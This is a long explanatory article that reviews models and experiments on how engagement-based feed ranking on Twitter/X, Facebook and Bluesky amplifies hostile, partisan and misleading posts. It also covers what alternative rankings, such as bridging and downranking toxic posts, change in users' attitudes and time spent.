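An engagement-based ranking can favour hostile posts even if most people dislike them, when the people who do like them engage more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 residents of the town open a local page that shows everyone the same list. Eighty click on the post about the nurses and 20 on the angry one about the closure. Four of the 80 then press "like", as do 12 of the 20, so the angry post gets more likes.

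If the page ranks by clicks, the nurses post ranks first, by 80 to 20. If a like counts as η (eta) extra clicks, the scores become 80 + 4η and 20 + 12η, and the angry post leads as soon as η exceeds 7.5. Some of the 80 will then click on the angry post because it is the first thing they see, which raises its score further.

Germano and colleagues turned this loop into a mathematical model. Readers and news items sit along a line, and readers prefer items from their own half of it. They are also more likely to click on items near the top of the list. After clicking, a reader may "highlight" an item, meaning like or share it, but only if it is close to the reader's own view. The list is ordered by popularity, with each click counting 1 and each highlight adding η. Working out where such a list settles is hard, because every click changes what the next person sees. The authors get round this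 by assuming that an item's average place in the list improves in a straight line with its expected popularity, which their simulations support. The result is a short formula:

clicks on items at position y ∝ (1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", f(y) is how common items at position y are, and μ(y) is how readily readers highlight them. If η, the weight on highlighting, is zero, clicks depend only on how common the items are. If moderate and extreme items are equally common, but readers highlight moderate ones at a rate of 0.1 and extreme ones at 0.3, then with η at 1, extreme items get 1.3 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.2 times as many clicks. With η at 100, they get 31 ÷ 11, or about 2.8 times as many. However large η becomes, this ratio can't exceed 3, the ratio of the highlighting rates.

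The proportional form is a simplification. In the fuller version, clicks depend on popularity only to the extent that readers favour the top of the list. If they read every list in random order, η would have no effect.

In this model, raising η provably increases engagement, polarisation and misinformation together. Polarisation here is the gap between what the two halves of the audience click on. It rose from 1.8 to 2.8 on the model's scale in a simulation that raised η from 0 to 100. These increases can happen without the platform or its users wanting them, because the platform only counts likes and users like only what they agree with.

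The result depends heavily on the assumption that people with extreme views highlight more. In the simplest case, the model sets the chance that a reader is someone who highlights at all to 1 − e^(−z²/2), where z is the reader's distance from the centre in standard deviations. That gives 0% at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. When the authors replaced this steep curve with a flat one, raising η still increased engagement but reduced polarisation and misinformation. There is good reason to think the real curve isn't flat for politics, though how steep it is also matters a great deal. The paper cites a study of over 10 million American Facebook users in which shares of political news were concentrated at the two ideological ends, while shares of sport and entertainment were not.

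The misinformation result deserves more caution. The model measures misinformation as distance from the truth, and in the main case it puts the truth at the midpoint between the two camps, so anything that moves clicks away from the midpoint increases misinformation by definition. That may suit questions where both extremes are wrong, but on many questions one side is closer to being right. According to the paper, the results may change when the truth lies far from the dividing line.

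### The loop with real readers

Two of the same researchers helped test the loop on people. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) showed American volunteers lists of ten articles about one event, with two articles from each of five positions between far left and far right. Each person clicked on one article and then reported whether they would like or share it on social media. The events concerned immigration, vaccination, climate change and gender policies.

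In a first experiment, 432 people saw lists of articles in random order so that the researchers could measure their ordinary habits. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely, so the top article was a little over twice as likely to get a click as the tenth, other things being equal. People preferred articles that matched their own position. Those at the far left and far right said they would like or share about half of what they clicked on (50% and 47%), against 30 to 40% for everyone else. This difference was much smaller than in the theoretical model, where the figures were 0%, 39% and 86%.

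In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, participants' choices reordered the list for those who came later. Some saw a neutral list that they all shared and that counted only clicks. Others saw one of three lists, for readers on the left, in the centre or on the right. Each of these used only that group's choices, and a like or share added as much popularity as 100 clicks. The articles' average final positions, where 1 is the top, were as follows.

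| Articles | Neutral list | Left readers' list | Right readers' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

On the neutral list, centrist articles ranked highest by a wide margin. On the right's list, extreme-right articles rose from near the bottom to the best average rank, but on the left's list, moderate-left articles still ranked above extreme-left ones. Readers on both the left and the right clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist articles. Centrist readers behaved much as before.

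This is real evidence of cause and effect, but the cause is a bundle. The second list differed from the first both in rewarding likes and in separating readers by politics, and the experiment never tried one without the other. D'Ignazi and colleagues could separate them only in simulations, where each change pushed readers towards more extreme articles and personalisation had the stronger effect on the whole. A weight of 100 is also very large. The number of independent runs was small, with three for each topic and type of list, and clicks within a run influence one another, so the statistical tests are less secure than 1,534 participants might suggest. (The pattern of results did hold when the researchers grouped neighbouring clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.)

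Participants' views in the experiment clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so the most active readers were not a tiny minority. The researchers classified each article by its outlet's politics, not its tone, so linking extreme views to hostility requires other evidence, such as the angry reactions that Rathje and colleagues counted.

Both models also rank by past popularity, whereas X and Facebook predict what each viewer will do. The loop should still operate on those platforms, since their models train on past reactions and active users react more. But a good predictor can learn that a quiet moderate has different tastes from an active extremist. Measuring how much of the effect remains would take data other than the lists in these experiments.

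### What people learn to write

The woman who wrote about the hospital also sees the replies and reposts, and they may influence what she posts next.

In 2021, psychologists at Yale University reported using software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets got more likes and retweets than usual, that user tended to express more outrage the next day. The effect was small. Someone used to five likes who got ten for an outraged tweet would be expected to express 2 to 3% more outrage the following day. Because a run of infuriating news might have increased both the outrage and the likes and retweets, the team also ran two experiments. In these, a total of 240 people chose between outraged and neutral posts on a simulated Twitter, and they learned to pick whichever kind the researchers rewarded with likes.

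The Yale team also found that users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to likes. They seemed to follow the behavior of others in their network. This suggests that people also learn by observation, which depends directly on the feed because the feed supplies what they observe.

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested this in four experiments with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with a larger share of moral and emotional political posts that favoured the participant's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to write such posts, and the more they overestimated it, the more they intended to write some themselves. The finding about beliefs is stronger than the one about intentions, because people may not do what they say they intend to, and participants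 in a simulation don't have to worry about embarrassing their friends. When the researchers used a ranking that favours posts approved by people on both political sides, participants underestimated how common some of the moral and emotional posts were.

People misjudge anger even without a skewed feed. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular tweets, and asked other people to judge the same tweets. The readers saw more outrage than the writers reported, especially readers who spent a lot of time following politics on social media. In further experiments, such misjudgements led people to think that their whole network was angrier and more hostile to the other side than it was. Tom may therefore see too many angry posts in his feed and also think that each writer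 is angrier than she is.

In 2020 a Facebook vice-president defended the company by saying that its site held a mirror up to society. Jay Van Bavel, who co-wrote several of the studies above, replies in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that the mirror distorts, because a small set of extreme voices dominates what people see. The evidence on perceived norms supports him, but it also suggests that the vice-president's claim could become a little truer over time, if people who think outrage is normal start to write more of it.

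The browser-extension experiment is the best sign that this happens outside the laboratory. People who no longer saw toxic posts wrote less toxic posts. The filter was assigned at random, so a spell of bad news cannot explain the difference. Part of the difference may just reflect less retaliation, though, because people can't respond to insults they don't see.

Payments give people a reason to provoke others even if they don't enjoy the attention. In July 2023 X began sharing advertising revenue with popular accounts, at first based on the advertisements shown among the replies to their posts. In late 2024 it switched to engagement from paying subscribers. A hundred furious replies may discourage someone who posts only for approval, but when replies bring in money, furious ones earn as much as friendly ones, so a person can profit from a post that almost everyone who answered it hated. No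 published study seems to have measured how much payments have changed what people write on X. Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing accounts just above and just below the audience size that X requires for payment, before and after the scheme began.

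## How much engagement ranking adds to hostile exposure

Suppose a combative politician with 200,000 followers insults the other party and gets 4,000 replies, while a mild colleague with 10,000 followers thanks some volunteers and gets 100. The insult got 40 times as many replies, but that ratio doesn't measure the effect of ranking. If each post reached its author's followers and nobody else, ranking contributed nothing to the difference, because the politician has 20 times as many followers and they replied at twice the rate.

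Many people also presumably follow this politician because he is combative. So the extra shares that Rathje and colleagues found for posts about the other side are not by themselves evidence of amplification. To measure amplification, researchers need to compare a feed ranked by engagement with one that isn't, either for the same people or for randomly assigned groups.

Twitter worked with outside academics on an early comparison of ranked and reverse-chronological feeds, which Huszár and colleagues published in 2022. It covered about two million users and used random assignment to a reverse-chronological feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the largest such studies. Ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news outlets over left-leaning ones, but Huszár and colleagues found no evidence that it amplified accounts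 from extreme groups. They measured whose posts travelled further, but not whether those posts were hostile.

### Twitter in February 2023

Milli and colleagues measured hostility by comparing ten posts from each person's ranked feed with ten from their chronological feed. They paid American Twitter users to install a browser extension, which copied the top of the ranked feed behind an overlay so that nobody read the posts before rating them. Participants then rated both sets of posts, mixed together in random order. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds. The collection ran in four rounds from 11 to 27 February 2023. People could take part once in each round, so the 806 participants supplied 1,730 pairs of feeds.

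| What participants rated | Newest posts | Ranked posts | Difference in standard deviations (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, from 0 to 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political posts only | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger, from 0 to 4 | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Partisanship, from 0 to 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Posts expressing out-group animosity | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |

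A standard deviation here measures how much the participants' chronological feeds differed from one another. For out-group animosity it is about 13 percentage points, so 0.24 standard deviations equals the 3-point rise in the table. Ranking therefore added about one hostile political post for every 32 posts shown. Bouchaud and colleagues, who audited Twitter's ranking separately in 2023, found that users saw an average of 30 tweets in a session. If the rest of the feed resembled the top ten, ranking raised the number of hostile political posts per session from about 2.6 to 3.5.

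The same result can be stated as a 36% increase, which sounds more alarming, but the increase is small compared with the variation between people. Hostile political posts made up about 22% of the chronological feed for someone one standard deviation above the average, nearly twice the share in the average ranked feed. Some of that variation is luck, because ten posts are a small sample. Even so, whom people followed probably made more difference than how Twitter ordered the posts.

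The anger scores are low because most tweets aren't about anything infuriating. An average of 0.55 is about halfway between "not at all" and "slightly" angry. The animosity question covered anger, frustration or hostility expressed by the author towards a person or group on the other side, so a frustrated complaint about a senator counted as well as abuse.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and 77% leaned left. They also read and rated every post, including many they would ordinarily have scrolled past. The results held when Milli and colleagues looked at only the first five posts in each feed instead of ten.

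Twitter's chronological feed, the baseline here, was itself influenced by engagement ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and users may have learned to write the kind of posts it ranks highly. If both happened, the newest posts were already angrier than they would have been on a site that had never ranked by engagement. The comparison would then understate the long-run effect, and a two-week audit can't measure by how much.

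### What the users said they wanted

In the study by Milli and colleagues, readers reported feeling slightly happier after the ranked posts, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The political posts in the ranked feed also left them thinking worse of the other side. The team had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the rankings that bring people back.

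The researchers asked participants whether they wanted each post and scored the answers 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. Ranked posts as a whole did slightly better than the newest posts, averaging 0.53 against 0.51. Ranked political posts averaged 0.47, against 0.52 for the newest political posts, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. Both political scores are well above zero, so participants said yes far more often than no, and the result does not show users rejecting what the algorithm gave them. But if the ranker had been finding angry political posts that users wanted, those posts should have scored higher than the newest ones.

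Survey answers have weaknesses too. People may give the answer that sounds respectable, and what they say may not predict what they do, which is why economists traditionally trust behaviour more. Twitter's internal tests showed that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. The audit therefore can't show which feed was better for its participants, but it does make it hard to explain the extra hostility as their deliberate choice.

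Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked posts by stated preference. They sorted the roughly twenty posts each person had rated by how much that person wanted to see them, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. These feeds contained less anger, partisanship and out-group animosity than Twitter's.

Nearly all the reduction in partisanship and animosity came from removing posts by the other side. The remaining posts showed less animosity towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as before. For instance, if Tom supports the party accused of closing the hospital, this feed would probably drop the woman's post but might well keep an equally hostile post about her party. The simulated feed also did not do significantly better than Twitter's on how the posts made readers feel about the two sides.

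The researchers avoided much of this drawback by breaking ties in stated preference in favor of posts without out-group animosity. This greatly reduced hostile posts without filling the feed with more posts from the reader's own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so the tie-breaker has a lot of influence.

These simulations were exploratory, whereas the researchers had registered their plan for the main comparison in advance. The simulations also drew on only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had picked. Participants might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

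### Three feeds on Bluesky

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, published in *Nature*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built their own ranker, unlike the researchers in the Twitter audit, who could not alter the one they observed. The new study used Bluesky, a social network that looks much like Twitter and lets outsiders supply the software that orders a user's feed. It randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election.

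The control feed showed the newest posts first. The engagement feed imitated those of the large platforms. It started with the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and the past week, selected those most similar to posts the user had already engaged with, and ranked them by predicted engagement.

The researchers called their third feed "diversified extremity". It also ranked most posts by predicted engagement, but it lowered the scores of posts about politics and social issues if a classifier rated them as toxic or if the author was a "super-poster", someone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours. About 1% of users post that often. The count restarted each day, so the penalty fell on people trying to dominate that day's conversation. The feed raised the scores of political posts that the classifier rated as constructive, meaning they made specific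 or well-reasoned points without disrespect.

A pilot version, which left out the super-poster penalty, shows how gentle such an adjustment can be:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) ÷ (T + C)

T and C are the classifier's probabilities that the post is toxic and that it is constructive, and ln is the natural logarithm, which keeps a few very popular posts from dominating the rest. A post with 1,000 likes that is probably toxic (T = 0.9, C = 0.1) scores 6.9 × 0.97, or 6.7. A post with the two probabilities reversed reaches the same score with about 740 likes. Compared with that constructive post, the toxic one is ranked as if it had about a quarter fewer likes than it does, so it still comes first if it is popular enough.

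Brady, Doyle and colleagues tried this rule on Bluesky posts from one week in May 2024. Toxic posts made up 2.9% of all posts on the platform, 4.3% of the 250 most-liked posts, and 2.8% of the top 250 under the new rule. The share of constructive posts rose from 0.9% in the most-liked list to 2.0% under the new rule.

The effect on outrage was larger in the main experiment. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content rose the most under engagement ranking, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The 80% figure probably describes outrage alone, because Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3%.

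Nearly a quarter of Bluesky posts contained political language, and the chronological feeds closely matched the platform as a whole. A 57.3% increase in political posts would therefore raise their share of the feed from just under a quarter to a little over a third. That is a much bigger change than one extra post per visit, although political posts aren't necessarily hostile.

The growth after the election matters as much as the size of either figure. It most likely happened because the audience changed. If people are angrier and respond more to outrage, a ranker that follows their responses will promote more of it, even if its formula stays the same. Amplification therefore depends on the users and the news as well as the code, so any single percentage soon becomes outdated.

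Brady, Doyle and colleagues also compared the feeds with a sample of about 100,000 posts a day from the whole of Bluesky. The engagement feed contained substantially more posts about social groups, morality and emotion than the platform did, and the diversified feed exceeded the platform by a smaller margin. A complete archive of Bluesky would therefore have contained a smaller share of such posts than the engagement feed. The researchers removed hate speech before ranking the posts, so the experiment can't show how engagement ranking would have treated it.

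The diversified feed consistently showed fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement feed. According to Kellogg Insight, Brady attributes this to muting extreme users and says the team made no top-down decisions about content. But the paper's supplement describes explicit penalties for toxic political posts and rewards for constructive ones, so some of the drop in toxicity came from the scoring itself. The experiment shows that the combination works, but it can't show how much muting prolific users would achieve without the classifier.

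### What people came to believe, and what they did

Each week, participants estimated how each party's supporters felt about the other party. People with the engagement feed perceived more partisan animosity, particularly after the election. Separately, participants rated how acceptable they found toxic political posts and how acceptable they thought other Bluesky users found them. The engagement feed made their guesses about other users less accurate.

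The two published accounts disagree about the direction of this error. Kellogg Insight reports that people thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying the opposite, that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. The first version is more likely to be right, because both accounts call the result a surprise and the researchers had expected seeing more toxicity to make it look more acceptable. Brady's explanation is that toxic posts often start fights, and people who see the fights conclude that others disapprove, which also fits only the first version.

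This need not contradict the earlier experiments on a simulated platform, in which engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to write moral and emotional political posts. Those experiments measured how common people thought such posts were, and people can believe that abuse is common while also believing that most people dislike it. If Bluesky users believed both, they had less reason to join in.

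Over eight weeks on Bluesky, the engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. The experiment therefore found no evidence that ranking changed what these users added to the platform's archive, as opposed to who saw which part of it. But hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts or with group-related, moral and emotional ones, so even a large proportional change would have been hard to detect. The browser-extension experiment, which hid toxic posts, did find that the posts people then wrote were less toxic. Both results could be right if a few combative users respond strongly to what they see and most people hardly respond.

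People with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more after the election than people with the engagement feed. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the diversified feed had not bored people into leaving, but the study required everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. People who are free to leave might behave differently. The enjoyment ratings are more informative because the rules gave people no reason to rate their enjoyment higher.

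### Which accounts gained

Efstratiou and colleagues reused the data from the February 2023 Twitter audit to study whose posts the ranking favoured. They paired each of 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one so that the sample's political makeup would not skew the results. They then counted how many of these 376 people each account reached in each feed.

The ranked feed concentrated attention on fewer accounts, showing participants about 11,800, against 22,900 in the chronological feed. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, reached 179 participants in the ranked feed and 94 in the chronological one. The other accounts that gained the most reach were mostly provocateurs and influencers, while those that lost the most included The Onion, the Associated Press, the New York Times and BBC World. Part of that loss may arise because the chronological feed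 favours frequent posters such as news organisations. A ranked feed may therefore look angrier partly because it contains fewer of their dry headlines.

Right-leaning accounts gained exposure among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, in line with the findings of Huszár and colleagues. To look for the reason, Efstratiou and colleagues related the gain or loss in exposure of 2,667 accounts to several account characteristics at once. Accounts that posted more "agitating" tweets, meaning ones that stir up conflict, gained exposure. So did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted, by about 4 extra viewers per 1,000 users. After adjustment for these and other differences, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones.

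Agitating tweets made up 30% of right-leaning accounts' output, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had also interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as chance would predict. Once the analysis accounted for agitation, left-leaning accounts still lost exposure relative to neutral ones. More surprisingly, accounts that posted more about politics also lost exposure. This suggests that the ranking amplified agitating tweets, and that political tweets benefited only to the extent that they were agitating.

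These findings don't establish cause. The characteristics together explained about a quarter of the variation in gains and losses, and the language model that labeled tweets "agitating" was only moderately accurate when one of the researchers checked 200 of them by hand. Musk may also have replied to accounts because they were already prominent in his own ranked feed, rather than his replies making them prominent.

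On 14 February 2023, three days into the audit's data collection, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had created a system for showing users his tweets first. If that is right, the feed the audit recorded reflected Musk's wishes as well as predicted engagement. The Bluesky experiment avoids this problem because its researchers wrote the ranking code.

### A cause that fits misinformation better than hostility

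In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) look for the cause of amplification in the scoring formula. Because the formula adds up the chances of different user actions, a high chance of one can make up for a low chance of another, which they call "engagement fungibility". They argue that this helps posts that attract quick reactions, such as likes and reposts, but few considered responses.

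In Li and Gao's data, among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on tweets linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% for high-credibility sites. Li and Gao then rebuilt the 2023 ranking system in a simulation, fitted it to tweets about the 2024 election, and tried other scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between the two kinds of source, and sometimes widened it. But adding a gate that reduced a tweet's score unless its predicted replies and quotations reached a minimum shifted simulated exposure away from low-credibility tweets without reducing overall engagement.

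The same gate could increase exposure to hostile posts. In the worked example with the 2023 weights, predicted replies contributed 0.027 to the score of the post thanking the nurses and 0.162 to that of the angry post about the hospital. A gate set at 0.1 would lower the first post's score and leave the second's unchanged. Li and Gao class replies as slow and thoughtful because they take effort to write, but furious replies take effort too. A formula that promotes misinformation through likes and reposts can promote hostility through replies, so fixing one problem may not fix the other.

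The simulation also depends on its assumptions about how users behave. It labels tweets by the websites they link to, not by their text, so it could not have labelled the hospital post, which has no link.

### Other platforms and later dates

| Study | Platform and period | Comparison | What engagement ranking changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter, published in 2022 | Random assignment to a chronological feed | Favoured right-leaning politicians and news outlets over left-leaning ones |
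| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | The same person's two feeds at one moment | Raised out-group animosity from 8.5% to 11.6% of posts |
| Brady, Doyle and colleagues | Bluesky, around the November 2024 election | Random assignment to feeds the researchers built | Raised outrage by about 37%, then by nearly 80% |

The 36% rise in animosity on Twitter and the 37% rise in outrage on Bluesky are similar largely by coincidence. On Twitter, readers judged whether a post was hostile to the other side. On Bluesky, software looked for moral outrage, which can be about a landlord or a film studio. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the experiment ran during an election campaign. The studies agree on the direction of the effect, which is stronger evidence than the matching percentages because the platforms and methods were so different. Epstein and colleagues add some support with data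 from X in autumn 2024, though they measured clashes of values.

The effect is harder to measure on TikTok and YouTube. According to 2021 reporting, TikTok's ranker predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it. This is engagement ranking, but if watch time dominates the score, the effect depends on whether hostile videos hold people's attention, which can't be inferred from findings about written posts and replies. A list of the newest posts from followed accounts is also a less natural baseline on a service that people open mainly to see videos from strangers. Researchers studying YouTube have instead used pairs of automated accounts, one copying a real person's viewing and the other following the site's recommendations. That work was mostly about politically extreme channels, so it doesn't give a figure for hostility either.

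The 2023 figures for Twitter don't transfer directly to today's X, because the service has since changed both its prediction model and its weights. The lower weight on replies should reduce the advantage of posts that provoke arguments, but the new model may be better at finding people who will argue. Getting a current figure would require collecting the two feeds again, preferably more than once, because amplification can change quickly. On Bluesky, the amplification of outrage roughly doubled during an eight-week experiment.

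## What changes when the ranking changes

If engagement ranking shows people extra hostile posts, a different ranking could remove them. Researchers have changed the feeds of thousands of people on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X to find out how a new ranking affects users and how much activity the platform would lose. In some studies political attitudes changed and in others they didn't, but the results conflict less than they seem to.

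Most of these experiments measured affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one. The usual tool is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees, which was about the average in the longest experiment.

### Facebook and Instagram with the newest posts first

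During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a reverse-chronological one. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms and did less while they were there, but showed no detectable change in polarisation or other political attitudes. The researchers had expected the switch to reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

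The chronological feed showed Facebook users less uncivil content and fewer slurs, but it also showed people on both platforms more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The drop in incivility fits the finding that engagement ranking on Twitter added hostility. These changes could easily have offset each other and left people's feelings where they were. The result is therefore good evidence that a return to chronological order would not have calmed Facebook's users within a few months, but weak evidence that hostile posts have no effect on them.

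On 26 September 2024, five social scientists disputed the study's comparison group in a letter published in *Science*, the journal that had published the study (Jackson, 2024, *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*). In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so people who kept the ranked feed were seeing less misinformation than usual. The original study had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and readers could have assumed that this was normal for Facebook.

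According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor-in-chief that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. The journal decided the study needed no correction, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

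The letter is about exposure to misinformation, so it doesn't show that the finding on attitudes was wrong. But it makes that finding harder to apply elsewhere, because the study compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. The letter also shows that Facebook could reduce misinformation by changing its ranking.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

Most people in the Meta experiment had presumably used ranked feeds for years, so it could only test the effect of removing the ranking. On X, researchers could also test the effect of adding it, because some users had chosen the chronological "Following" feed over the ranked "For You" feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users in the summer of 2023 to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the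 4,965 people who finished, roughly three quarters had started on the ranked feed.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with an asterisk where the result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
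| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.11 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 54th percentile. Of the people who switched to the ranked feed, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the ranking off did not move views back. A lack of data doesn't explain this, since that part of the experiment had three times as many participants.

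Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also showed 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. Suppose Tom, who has always used the chronological feed, turns the ranking on. He sees posts by a conservative activist he had never heard of, likes them and follows the activist. If Tom turns the ranking off a month later, he still sees the activist's posts, because the chronological feed shows posts from everyone he follows.

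The researchers checked this by collecting the chronological feeds of people in each group. After people had spent seven weeks with the ranking on, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the ranking off made no significant change to the kinds of accounts they followed, so they still had the following lists that the ranking had helped to build.

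The asymmetry may instead come from differences between the people who choose each feed. Those who choose a chronological feed are somewhat older and more educated, and more of them use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to be in control, that could make them react differently to a ranked feed.

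The experiment is good evidence that ranking can change people's opinions, at least on X in 2023 and mainly among Republicans and independents. It provides little evidence about hostility, because the researchers classified posts by their politics and the type of account but did not measure how angry the posts were.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues tested hostility more directly in a study that *Science* published in 2025. They left people on X's ranked feed and used a browser extension to move posts up or down if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or animosity towards the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving such posts down for ten days reduced affective polarisation by 2.1 degrees on the thermometer. The American average has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the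 reduction equals roughly three and a half years of that rise, but it is small compared with a typical gap of 40 degrees.

The researchers chose which posts to move based on how hostile the posts were, so this experiment is the clearest evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other side. It ran for ten days, which is too short to show whether the change would last.

It is less clear whether demoting such posts reduces engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that demoting anti-democratic posts caused no measurable loss of engagement. But engagement fell in an internal Facebook test that demoted posts users had rated "bad for the world." Facebook's category was much broader, which may explain the difference.

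### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a longer and larger test. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these algorithms to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of randomly chosen participants, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

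Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, although this change alone was not statistically significant. People seemed to feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, so part of the improvement may be that they liked their own side less. They also trusted people in general a little more.

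The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for it. People also did not know more about the news, even when the new ranking added news to their feeds.

The table below shows the results for each ranking. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, the other columns are in minutes a day, and an asterisk again marks significance at the 5% level.

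| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
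| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

The experience column combines answers to questions such as whether people had recently learned something useful or seen something bad for the world on a platform. Add News reduced polarisation the most but also made people's reported experiences worse. News is often unpleasant, and the inserted posts came from accounts that participants did not follow.

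Participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X, so small changes in minutes are proportionally larger than they look. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking cut time on Facebook by about 7% and raised time on X by about 16%. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier ranking need not conflict with a platform's business. That may be true of X, but a 7% loss would matter to a company that sells advertising. The extension changed all three platforms at once, and total time across them barely changed under this ranking, so some of X's gain may be time that people would otherwise have spent on Facebook. X might gain less if it adopted the ranking alone.

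The headline figures for time need particular caution. The researchers report an average loss of 0.37 minutes on Facebook and an average gain of 0.32 minutes on X across all five rankings, but their supplement gives nearly identical numbers for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five separate results for X is a gain of only 0.13 minutes.

### How bridging ranking works

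Bridging ranking favours posts approved by people who usually disagree with each other. X uses it in Community Notes, the feature that adds reader-written context to posts. Diverse Approval applied it to the feed itself.

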